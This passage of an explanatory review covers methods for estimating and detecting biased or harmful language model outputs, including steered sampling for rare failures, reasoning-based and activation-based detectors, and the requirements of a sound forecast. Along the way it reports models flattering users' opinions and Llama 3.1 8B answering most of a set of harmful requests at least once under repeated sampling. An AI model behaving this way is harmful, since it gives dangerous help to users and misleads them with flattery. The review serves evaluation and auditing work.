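
The gap can be negative, in which case the formula for ψ fails. The existing method would work better for offensive statements about a group, since a judge can label those one response at a time.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The extrapolation needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and direct sampling is an expensive way to get them. If a prompt produces a biased response one time in 10,000, a tester who samples 500 responses has a 95 percent chance of seeing none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by sampling from a version of the model that they have steered towards the unwanted behaviour. They then correct for the steering by weighting each response x by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

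$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{steered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here h is 1 if a judge finds the behaviour in the response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the steered model shows the behaviour in 50 of 500 responses, and the original model was on average a thousandth as likely as the steered model to write those 50. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000.

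The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The experiments covered harmful requests, false statements and flattery of the user's opinions. They did not test differences in treatment between social groups, but they do show that checking one response per request can miss many harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once using the most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

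A tester could adapt this method to bias by steering the model along a direction for a stereotype. The tester would need access to the model's internals, and the estimate could be too low if the steered model rarely produced some kinds of biased output that the original model can produce.

### Reasoning that precedes a biased answer

The methods above estimate rates. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to identify individual biased answers from the reasoning a model writes before answering. They collected 125,487 answers to BBQ questions from two Qwen3 models and counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and fitted the stereotype. By this definition, 0.72 percent of the answers were biased. Another language model labelled the reasoning for behaviours such as making unsupported assumptions about a group, bringing in outside knowledge about it, and "overthinking",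 which includes returning to the same options more than three times. A logistic regression then estimated the probability of a biased answer from these labels, the question's type and topic, the prompt and the model.

On answers held back for testing, the regression had an AUC of 0.98, but a detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when biased answers are rare. For example, a detector might catch 80 percent of biased answers and wrongly flag 2 percent of the others. Among 100,000 answers, 720 are biased at the rate above. The detector would flag 576 of these and 1,986 unbiased ones, so only 22 percent of its flags would be correct. The area under the precision–recall curve reflects this problem because it averages the share of correct flags as the detector goes from strict to lenient. The regression's area was 0.44, compared with about 0.007 for random guessing. That is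 good enough to choose which answers a person should review, but not to treat every flagged answer as biased.

Overthinking was the strongest predictor among the behaviours. On ambiguous questions with a simple prompt, the coefficients imply that it multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 18. The paper reports that unsupported assumptions about a group were not a significant predictor, but the coefficient behind that result applies only to clear questions with the simple prompt. On ambiguous questions, where most biased answers occurred, the coefficients imply that such assumptions multiplied the odds by about nine. Even the riskiest combinations of behaviours led to a biased answer only about 30 percent of the time.

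Some of the regression's accuracy must come from facts known before the model writes anything, such as the question's topic. Other things being equal, the odds of a biased answer were about 66 times as high for questions about physical appearance as for those about gender identity. Ramineni and colleagues don't report how well the topic and type of question predict bias without the reasoning labels. Those labels require the finished reasoning, which often already contains the conclusion, so the comparison would show how much of the result is genuine prediction.

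Checking a model's reasoning can stop a biased answer before a user sees it. In one experiment, models answered each question eight times, a judge discarded answers with suspicious reasoning, and the majority of the rest became the final answer. For Llama 3 8B, taking the majority of all eight answers gave a biased result 12.4 percent of the time. Discarding the suspicious answers first lowered this to 7.4 percent.

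The method carried over only partly to a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. The judge's verdicts correlated with biased answers at 0.08 to 0.41, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 for existing methods. The model's reasoning was very short and showed no overthinking, which was the most useful warning sign. These questions also came from BBQ, so the method was not tested on a new task.

In a second experiment, GPT-OSS predicted the risk of reoffending for 500 criminal defendants. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.38 with each case's contribution to unequal error rates, compared with 0.32 for a simple rating of bias from 0 to 5. But the paper's formula counts a contribution from every defendant whom the model labels high risk, whether or not race affected the label, so the judge may have been detecting harsh predictions as well as biased ones.

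### Detecting bias from activations

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for signs of failure in a model's activations instead of its written reasoning. They use sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then group features that respond to similar texts. In Gemma 2 2B this produced 270 groups, with apparent functions such as checking facts or retrieving the names of countries. To detect a failure, they compare the activity of these groups during a response with their typical activity in good and bad responses. They summarise the comparison in 12 numbers, which they feed into a logistic regression.

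The detector works on completed responses and, according to the paper, is not a monitor that acts before the model writes. For social bias, the researchers used BBQ, where the answer key already shows whether a finished answer is biased. The detector is therefore useful only if it also works on text without a key, such as a reference letter. However, the researchers trained and tested it within each dataset. Many BBQ questions also share a template, so a random split can put near-copies of a test question in the training data.

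The accuracy of such a detector depends heavily on the kind of failure. For false statements, its average AUC was 0.68 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.84 in the 9B version, higher than that of probes on the raw activations or measures of the model's uncertainty. For failures to refuse harmful requests, it was 0.99 in both models, higher than that of methods based on perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model). Because the results differ so much between the two kinds of failure, they can't be used to predict how well the detector would find biased answers in a new task.

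A true prediction would have to use only information available before the model answers, such as its activations for the question. The probes in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* came closer to this, since they could often detect what kind of answer a model was about to select.

### What a real forecast needs

A forecaster should publish a probability or a range before anyone runs the test, because otherwise they can choose whichever measure or cut-off fits the results. For example, they might predict that a model will select women for interview between two and four percentage points more often than men for a certain job. The test should also use tasks and groups that were not used to develop the method. A detector trained on thousands of BBQ answers may have learned what BBQ questions look like, and the weak correlations between bias scores and behaviour are a reason to doubt that success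 on one task will carry over to another.

The forecast should give a separate figure for each group, which takes more data than estimating an overall rate. If only 30 of the 300 clean responses in the first example concern disabled people, the upper bound for that group is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. An auditor would need about 530 clean responses per group to be 95 percent confident that the rates for ten groups are all below 1 percent.

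Forecast probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that about 5 percent of the responses given a 5 percent forecast turn out to be biased. AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. The NeuroCogMap detector gives good and bad responses equal total weight in training, as if they were equally common. If 0.72 percent of responses were biased, as in the Qwen3 data, an output of 0.5 from a detector trained this way would correspond to a real probability of about 0.7 percent, and an output of 0.9 to about 6 percent. The ranking would be unaffected, but adding up the raw outputs would greatly overestimate the number of biased responses.

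Finally, forecasts should be compared with testing the task directly, which can be cheap. At the Chilean surname study's prices, testing 500 matched pairs would cost less than 50 cents. Direct tests cost more when people have to judge the responses, and the judges may disagree. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias in 26 percent of responses to questions designed to reveal it (95 percent confidence interval, 20 to 31 percent), but the rate differed significantly between graders. To match that test's precision on similar questions, a forecast from a general bias score would need to come within about five percentage points of the true rate. Forecasts are most useful where direct testing is impractical because the bias is too rare, the data are private or the task doesn't exist yet.
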